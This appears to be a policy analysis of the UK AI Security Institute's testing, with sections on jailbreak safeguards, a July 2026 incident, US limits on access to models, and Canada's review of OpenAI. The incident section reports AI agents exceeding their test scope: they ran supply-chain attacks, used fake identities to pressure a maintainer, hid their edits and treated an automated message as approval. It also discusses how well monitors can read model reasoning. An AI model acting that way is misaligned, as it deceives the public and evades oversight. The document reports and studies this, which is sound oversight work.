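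Under its own framework, OpenAI may release a highly capable model only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and an internal advisory group reviews the evidence. OpenAI focused mainly on preventing universal jailbreaks in that assessment, so leaving seven of them unrepaired would have been hard to justify. But OpenAI wrote the rule and judged its own compliance, and it could have changed the rule or the judgment. There is no sign that the group considered stopping the launch because of a British finding.

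A ban on releasing models that can be jailbroken would have blocked every system the institute has tested, since it has found a universal jailbreak in each one. A government with power over releases would still have to decide how much resistance is enough. To do so, it would need measurements like the institute's, such as how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak and how many warnings the attempt sets off.

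A company that runs a model on its own computers can also keep repairing its safeguards after launch, and an improvement to the monitors then protects every conversation at once. The monitors on ChatGPT Agent, for example, cover all of its traffic. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies and the developer can't patch those copies. Testing an open-weight model after release is too late to fix anything, so the decision to release it is nearly the only safeguard.

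## AI agents that broke the rules of British cyber tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of the British institute's hacking tests tried to deceive and attack members of the public, although nobody had asked them to. This differs from the danger assumed in safeguard testing, which comes from a person who wants a model to do harm. The institute caught the agents itself, published an account a week later and paused its riskiest tests for about two months. The incident is an unusual case of influence because the clearest changes it led to were in the institute's own practice.

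### What an agent may do in a test

As in the institute's earlier hacking tests, the agent is a model that chooses its own commands. Its task in these tests is to find a protected piece of data on a cyber range, or simulated network. Testers can limit it with technical barriers, such as a blocked internet connection, or with instructions, which the agent may ignore. An action is "unsanctioned" if it goes beyond what the testers authorised, even if they did not forbid it. This matters in the July case because the rules the agents broke were mostly unstated. The institute had not specifically told them to stay off the live internet or to avoid manipulating people.

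That excuses the models' behaviour only a little. A security consultant hired to attack a practice network wouldn't need a written rule against tricking strangers into running malicious code. The institute had thought that models trained to behave well might not need such a rule either.

### The July incident

The test was a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from the institute's other systems. But staff left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and they switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. At the time, they used finer network controls in all their evaluations except the hacking tests.

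Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Most came from one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. The agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to carry out.

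One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Once one agent had left accounts and instructions online, the next could repeat the behaviour more easily.

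On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

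People outside the institute stopped the most serious attempt. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect and that several attempts had nearly succeeded. Even so, people who had never agreed to take part in a government test had to deal with a fraudulent contributor.

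The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. The institute also contacted other affected parties and published a technical report alongside its summary. The agents had used an internet connection that the testers gave them on purpose, and the institute stressed that the agents had not escaped from their sandbox or tried to attack its systems.

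### Why the agents did it

The test was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a badly configured prompt made the challenge appear to the agent to be impossible to solve within the intended scope. But other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI thinks the agents misbehaved mainly because they kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people.

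It is "uncertain" whether the agent knew that the people were real, according to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The confusion had a clearer source in four other incidents, all in tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic says that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

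If an agent believes that everyone it meets is fictional, its lies are weaker evidence that it would knowingly hurt someone, though that hardly helps the maintainer. Companies also routinely run agents in test environments, so an agent that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a test could do real damage if just one network is misconfigured.

The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its own earlier findings had given it some warning. In April 2026 its engineers described an agent that worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside a sandbox, despite the engineers' countermeasures. It also published findings on cheating in cyber tests on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. Neither finding predicted an attack on strangers, but both showed agents looking well beyond their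 assigned tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The institute next measured how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly. To avoid another incident, it used Petri, a tool that simulates the entire scenario with language models. The agent issues commands and sends messages as usual, but language models invent the replies, and nothing reaches a real computer or person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says the institute ran these tests before Astra's public release, with the cyber classifiers off, and asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation.

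Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope project in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, although the institute gave it a smaller set of tests. The attacks broadly resembled July's, with malicious code and fake identities to support it. In some runs, Astra argued against correct security reviews.

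The institute then took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to four of 49 (8%). Anyone who runs agents can easily add such an instruction, and July's testers probably should have. But it did not prevent every attack in these difficult scenarios, so it cannot replace a technical barrier.

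Astra often requested permission before it attacked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. It is somewhat reassuring that an attentive supervisor could have refused these requests, but people use agents largely so that they don't have to pay attention.

The institute's main caveat was that Astra may have recognised the simulation. Constantin reports that the institute thought this might explain some of Astra's behaviour. The simulated reviewers may also have been easier or harder to fool than real ones, so the 29.2% is not the chance that an attack would succeed outside the laboratory. The comparison covered only OpenAI's models, so it can't show whether Astra was worse than Mythos 5, the model behind most of the July actions.

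By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* found something "unintentionally comical" in OpenAI's comparison of the two generations and pointed to independent tests that had revealed scope violations.

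Both sets of results could be right. Ordinary programming work rarely gives an agent a reason to attack someone else's software, but a difficult hacking challenge might. If so, customers can't assume that a model that behaves well on one kind of job will behave well on another. OpenAI made a similar point on 9 September, when it revised the card to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The institute had tested Astra by then, but OpenAI's change log doesn't mention the tests as a reason for the revision, so they may not have prompted it.

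### What the institute changed

The institute announced on 1 October that, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), it had made the three security changes it promised in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments.

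Under the August plan, staff would have to justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. The new monitoring would flag or block out-of-scope actions during each test, so that staff would not discover them days later. Test designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its remit, and would check that the intended solution worked.

Restricting an agent's internet access during a test could lead the government to underestimate the danger, because a real attacker has the whole internet and the same model may score higher with it. A compromise is to let agents download tools from approved sites but stop them from posting anything or contacting anyone. That would have prevented most of what happened in July and kept the test nearly as realistic, unless the point was to see whether an agent would try to manipulate people. A simulation like Petri is better suited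 to that question.

Monitoring is less dependable than a blocked connection, partly because it relies on what the developer provides. The institute planned to monitor its cyber tests by reading summaries of the model's reasoning. When it tested Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs, according to a section of OpenAI's system card on the institute's findings. Astra was also much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, obeying constraints on the content in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. The institute did not directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and couldn't complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. In December 2026 it warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

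The institute called the October changes a first phase and said it could resume "most" of its evaluation activity, which implies that some tests were still on hold. In August it had said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and intended to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. The summaries of its blog posts up to 26 October include no results from the audit or the review, but they do include an analysis, published on 23 October, of why Mythos 5 attempted the supply-chain attack.

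By 1 December the institute was again publishing results from hacking tests run with safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a new simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in.

The pause overlapped with the release of Astra, the first model OpenAI classed as having reached its Critical level of hacking ability. Poor containment therefore reduced the institute's testing capacity just as a model arrived that a government would want to put through its hardest tests.

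### Who checks the tester?

No regulator seems to have set rules for how the institute should run hazardous tests. The institute had its own sandboxing guidelines, which recommend fitting the containment to the test. On 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action, the international network that includes the British and Canadian institutes announced its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Australian government has also published *Securing AI testing environments*. Such guidance helps careful testers, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for stopping a test that is run carelessly.

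It is also unclear how responsibility is divided between the tester, who connects the model to a network, and the developer, who agrees to supply it without its usual filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a separate case at Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI's models got internet access by mistake and hacked a real site with the same name as the test's invented company. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards beforehand.

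A government tester should at least meet the standard it would expect of a developer: contain the model, monitor it, tell anyone affected, and publish what went wrong. The institute fell short on containment and monitoring. It did well on disclosure, since it admitted within a week to mistakes that few outsiders could have traced to it. But its description of the incident as behaviour surfacing in "a controlled evaluation" was generous, because the institute controlled the sandbox but not the agent's contact with the public. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists the institute as the "deployer", the party that put the system to use, which seems right.

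The institute said publicly that the incident "warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", Out-Law News reported. So far most of the scrutiny has come from the institute and its partners. Its own staff investigated, and the NCSC, another part of government that works closely with it, helped with the repairs. METR has the expertise for an outside review, but under its old name, ARC Evals, it was one of the British taskforce's first partners in 2023. In August the institute was still working out the scope of the review with METR.

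A reviewer who comes by invitation, with a scope that both sides have agreed, has the same weakness as the institute has when it tests a developer's model, though none of this suggests that METR would go easy on the institute. An inspector with a legal right to see the transcripts and halt a test would be a stronger check. Parliament could create such an inspector without changing the institute's voluntary relationship with companies.

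The summer's other incidents are a good reason for the government not to leave such dangerous tests to industry. Models broke into real systems during tests run by OpenAI and by private evaluators, so handing the work over would not obviously have protected anyone, and the government would have known less about what the models could do.

### What the developers did in response

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their security in the summer of 2026, but linked the changes to their own incidents or to the growing abilities of their models. According to its system card, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluation after its models breached Hugging Face. It strengthened them when it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including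 in training. It later added similar monitoring for customers, citing its experience of using the model internally.

Anthropic acted in response to the series of incidents at its evaluation partner. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations between April and July, and that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. Anthropic's review of these cases does not cover the British incident, though the company said it planned to assess those transcripts as well. It told Axios that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more.

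No known change has therefore been attributed to the British incident. The companies had strong reasons to act without it, because their own models had broken into real organisations, whereas the attempts in the British test failed. The institute's report may have added some pressure by showing that two companies' models could behave this way under a third party's supervision, which makes it harder to blame carelessness by one developer's engineers. Any such effect would be hard to separate from the alarm over the other incidents.

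Developers may now also be influencing the institute. OpenAI promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. This is sensible, since a developer often knows first what a new model can do. It could become a problem if a company made access conditional on controls that also limited what testers could learn. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, and it let the institute test Astra with the classifiers off within about five weeks of the July incident.

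Others responded to the summer's events by calling for legislation, but AISI proposed shared standards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October 2026, argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially now that dangers can appear while a model is still in development. AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. The companies will therefore have a say in the standards for their own laboratories and can decide whether to follow them.

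## Models released or shared before Britain could test them

Every test of an unreleased closed model described so far depended on its developer's permission. Developers have also released models before the British institute could test them, and in September 2026 the US government asked two developers to temporarily withhold new models from the institute.

### Slow access in 2024 and a late test at Google

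At the Bletchley Park summit, ten companies accepted that governments should help to test new models. Five months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given the British institute early access, with Google DeepMind the main exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

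Clark's difficulty turned out to be temporary. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer, and by December OpenAI had let it test o1. Clegg's objection has lasted longer because Britain is not the home government of American companies, and more experience with testing doesn't change that.

A dispute in 2025 was partly about what counts as a release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, calling it experimental, and published a first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a campaign group. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before, and asked it to say which government bodies had tested each model and when.

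Google told Time magazine that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 as they had its other models. Time also reported that Google shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

The parliamentarians had a better case on transparency than on testing. The Seoul text asked companies to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments". Google's headquarters are in California, so the text did not oblige it to give Britain the model before release. But Google's answer did not address the timing. Labelling a model experimental does not protect the public from a serious flaw if they can use the model before testers find it.

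### Models anyone can download

The institute often tests open-weight models after release. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published, as it does for a closed model, but it can test the published model without permission. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have no publicly known testing agreement with Britain.

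A late test can still show which attacks British companies should prepare for.

In August 2026 the US government met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review of advanced models, but it would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Britain therefore can't count on the US government to have tested an open-weight model either.

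### How Washington became involved

In the summer before the White House's request of September 2026, the US government had begun to decide who could use new American models. In June the Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's latest models, and the government imposed export restrictions. These effectively barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models, and the government later lifted the restrictions.

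About two weeks after the export order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

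President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month promising a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. But OpenAI's executives said no such framework existed yet, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* said cooperation didn't seem very voluntary in the meantime.

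By July the US government was also approving the lists of organisations that could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC and are cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House still described participation as voluntary.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had good reason to take a White House request seriously. Anthropic had just seen how a binding order could harm its business.

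### September and October 2026, day by day

On 1 September Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was for vetted users. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations", and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more American and foreign partners.

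OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September. The institute had tested Astra before its release, so Britain still had access to at least one American developer.

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launch, although American testers had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not address the institute's lack of access to the model before launch.

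On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day, but it isn't publicly known whether they discussed the institute.

Politico reported on Thursday 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

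A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it had no access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

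Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 28 September, while the request was apparently still in effect. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first model in the cheaper Sonnet line with the kind of cyber safeguards Anthropic had kept for its best models.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had privately lobbied for the change. Narayan was due to argue in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

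Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, because Mythos 5.1 launched 40 days before the reported reversal and a test before that launch would have had to begin in August.

### Which models did the institute miss?

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the institute clearly did not receive before release. The reports show when the other models came out, but not who had them beforehand.

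| Model | Released | Link to the dispute | British test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic did not submit it | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Same model as Mythos 5.1, with tighter safeguards | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | None known | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Kelly links it to the request | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Kelly links them to the request | Not confirmed |
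| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Released while the request apparently stood | Not confirmed |

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood Politico to mean that the White House had asked the companies not to share the three models released on 22 September. Other accounts of the story refer only to "new" models. The three models had already been out for two days when Politico published, so a request to delay their pre-release testing must have reached the companies before they came out. A request that arrived on 23 or 24 September could only have affected later models.

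Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators, "including" METR and an organisation called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. There may have been others, but if Anthropic had given the British government early access, it would have had an obvious reason to mention it that week.

METR's work could not replace a British hacking test. METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It didn't try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

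In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation reported in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026). Within three weeks of restricting Mythos 5.1 to vetted American users, Anthropic was selling ordinary customers a model with at least comparable hacking ability, though with stronger safeguards.

Once Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were on sale, the institute could presumably buy access and attack their public safeguards. It would still have needed Anthropic's help to measure what the models could do with the cyber filters off. The dispute may therefore have deprived the institute of more than a few weeks' head start, particularly with Mythos 5.1, whose looser safeguards would have made it the more useful version for a capability test.

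The institute's pause in its riskiest tests also lasted through September, so even with access to Mythos 5.1, it might not have run its usual hacking tests before the launch. It could have used simulations instead, as it did with Astra.

### Were later models tested in time?

Access seems to have improved after 11 October, but there is little public evidence that the institute tested particular models before launch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company and the institute published separate reports on the July incident at the same time, on 23 October. The two organisations were still working together, whatever caused the exclusion in September.

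XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about why. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised that they were being evaluated. The institute had evidently examined newer models by then, but possibly only after their release.

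The institute's hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it had access to one of OpenAI's latest models by 1 December. The publication date can't show whether testers had the model before customers did, or whether they had it long enough for OpenAI to act on their findings.

No developer is publicly known to have postponed any of these launches so that Britain could finish a test. For the institute, this is the most discouraging part of the episode, because a company that thought the British findings were essential to a safe release would have had reason to wait for them, or at least to say publicly that it was launching without them.

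### The reasons each side gave

The senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the US wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and it claimed priority "because they're American companies". The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security argument is reasonable up to a point. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may find them in the software that runs American power stations or banks. The US government wants to fix those flaws before more people learn about them, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak.

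It is less convincing for the institute, whose testers normally have only API access, so the model itself can't be stolen from them. Britain's intelligence agencies, which work with the institute, are also among America's closest partners. The companies may be the larger risk. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

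The institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra is also hard to reconcile with the claim of a consistent policy. The US government may have reviewed Astra first and then allowed Britain access. If so, the policy was about the order of testing, which would not by itself explain why British testers had still not received Mythos 5.1 weeks after its launch.

Even a rule that only sets the order of testing can keep Britain from testing a model before launch. If a company gives the US government a model 30 days before launch and the review takes all 30 days, British testers who have to wait for the result get no time with it. To give them the ten business days that METR had with Opus 5.5, the company would need to delay its launch by two weeks while competitors released their own models.

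Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left the institute out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not link its decision to Mythos 5's behaviour in the July incident. The timing still suggests a possible link. Anthropic may have resented the embarrassment or, more defensibly, worried about giving a less restricted model to an institute that was still repairing its test environment. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the company's reference to coordinating with the US government suggests a simpler one.

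The dates don't fully fit that simpler explanation either. Butcher says the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the model launched on September 1. Either the White House made its wishes known earlier, or Anthropic excluded the institute before the request arrived. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far.

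The word "ordered" may also be wrong, since Politico and the Reuters reports describe a request. Neither government appears to have published the text of the request, so outsiders cannot check when it began, what it covered or whether officials attached a threat.

The reversal is less well supported than the request. A British official confirmed the request to a second news organisation, but *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, relied on The Telegraph for its account of the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to Butcher's summary of The Telegraph's story, the institute also regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The later cooperation makes the reversal believable,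 but its terms are unknown.

If Reuters described the reversal correctly, American developers may share models with Britain without angering the administration, but they still don't have to.

### A company's refusal compared with a government's request

If Anthropic had simply refused to submit Mythos 5.1, British ministers could have asked what was wrong and offered tighter confidentiality or a shorter test. They could also have publicly criticised the company while its competitors were still cooperating. Anthropic has business with the British government, and a refusal would have strengthened the case for compulsory testing.

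Those methods work badly when the US government objects. It is hard to shame a company for doing what its own government asks, and improving the test doesn't help if the objection isn't about the test. The request also covered two leading developers at once, so ministers couldn't hold one up as an example to the other. They had to negotiate with the White House, where AI competes with everything else Britain wants from the United States.

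A developer that wants to avoid an awkward test can also use such a request as an excuse, letting outsiders assume that Washington is responsible. Another developer may want the test but feel unable to say so, and outsiders could not tell the two cases apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments to "pace the frontier" in the same month that his company was withholding models from one of them. This might be hypocrisy, or Anthropic might have had little choice.

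For this reason, the Mythos 5.1 case is weak evidence about developers' goodwill but much better evidence that goodwill isn't enough, because a developer's consent does little to ensure testing if a third party can persuade the developer to wait.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They suggest helping British companies that test AI to become trusted providers, and researching ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would make the institute more resilient, but neither activity would let it find a flaw in a particular model in the two weeks before launch, so they would supplement early access rather than replace it.

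### Could a British law have secured access?

Parliament can pass a law that applies to a foreign company, but British officials can't seize a model from a data centre in the United States. In practice they would need leverage over the company, such as its access to British customers, its London office or its money in Britain. Ofcom's power to fine foreign online platforms depends on the same kind of leverage.

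A simple testing rule would ban the sale of a frontier model in Britain until the institute had tested it for a fixed period, with its filters off where necessary. The rule could have covered Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, if their developers wanted to sell them in Britain. Each developer would have had to either let the institute test its model early or launch it later in Britain.

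That law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. Parliament could go further and require any developer that does business in Britain to submit all its frontier models, including those it sells only elsewhere. There is a reasonable case for this, since a hacker abroad can use a model to attack a British hospital even if the model is not sold in Britain. But a company could more easily resist such a demand, and ministers might hesitate to ban its ordinary products over a model it had never offered in Britain.

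A binding American order would be even harder to overcome. If British law required an American company to share a model and an American export order forbade it, the company would almost certainly obey the American order, because the United States has jurisdiction over its headquarters, staff and computers. The company might then leave the British market or delay its launches there, which could make British users safer but would not let the institute test the model.

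Britain's dispute with Apple is a discouraging precedent because American pressure seems to have weakened a legal power of the kind the institute lacks. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had used an existing surveillance law to demand access to encrypted data that Apple's customers stored online. Apple withdrew the strongest form of that encryption from British users instead of providing access. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though later reports described a new one limited to British users.

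The September 2026 request was a stronger argument for a British law than an export order or the Apple dispute, because it was apparently not binding. A company that wanted to cooperate with the institute could have told the White House that the law required it to. Officials could then have turned the request into an order, as the June restrictions showed, but that would have taken more effort and made the dispute public sooner. A law would therefore have helped most against a reluctant company or an informal request, and least against a determined American government.

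An agreement between the two governments could do more for models held in the United States. The British and American institutes have a precedent in their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. If both countries began testing on the same day, the US would still review models before launch, and Britain would not have to wait for the American review to finish. The governments would also need to agree on what happens when one asks for more time.

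## Canada's review of OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Canadian institute's best-known assignment followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months before the shooting without telling the police, and the federal government asked the institute to examine the company's safety procedures. OpenAI promised changes, but it had made or promised most of them before the institute became involved. The institute does not seem to have published any findings.

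### From the ban to the meetings with ministers

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the future attacker's ChatGPT account. Some of the messages contained scenarios of gun violence, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. OpenAI's reviewers closed the account but did not report it to the police. Employees had considered alerting Canadian police but decided that the messages did not indicate an imminent risk, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Osman's *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026).

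On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. Six of the eight victims were children, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

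After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account. The company had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it had missed her.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban on 20 February, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Solomon and three cabinet colleagues met the team on 24 February and complained afterwards that the company had presented no "substantial new safety measures". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI replied by letter on 26 February, and Solomon spoke to its chief executive, Sam Altman, by video on 4 March.

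### What OpenAI promised, and what it had already changed

The most important change was to OpenAI's rule for telling the police about a user. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote in the letter that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the account they banned, so it did not meet the threshold for a police report. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rule.

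Ministers deserve little credit for this change. OpenAI wrote in its letter that it began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. It didn't say when the new rule took effect.

The missing date matters because, if the rule was in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned. A company that lowers its reporting threshold has an obvious reason to review cases it closed under the old one. By OpenAI's own assessment, the attacker's account would have qualified for a report under the new rule. The police might then have visited the attacker in time, or they might have found no grounds to act.

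On 4 March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The minister said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way. OpenAI wouldn't comment to Osman on the request. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a spokesperson described the call but did not specifically confirm that the company would apply its new standards to old cases. Reassessing those cases might find other dangerous users, but it is one of the company's least well confirmed promises.

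| Change | Before or after ministers stepped in | How well it is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling the police | Work began before | OpenAI says it has made the change |
| Direct contact with Canadian police | After, at ministers' request | OpenAI promised it in writing |
| Review of earlier flagged cases | Solomon asked on 4 March; Altman reportedly said it had begun | Solomon's account only |
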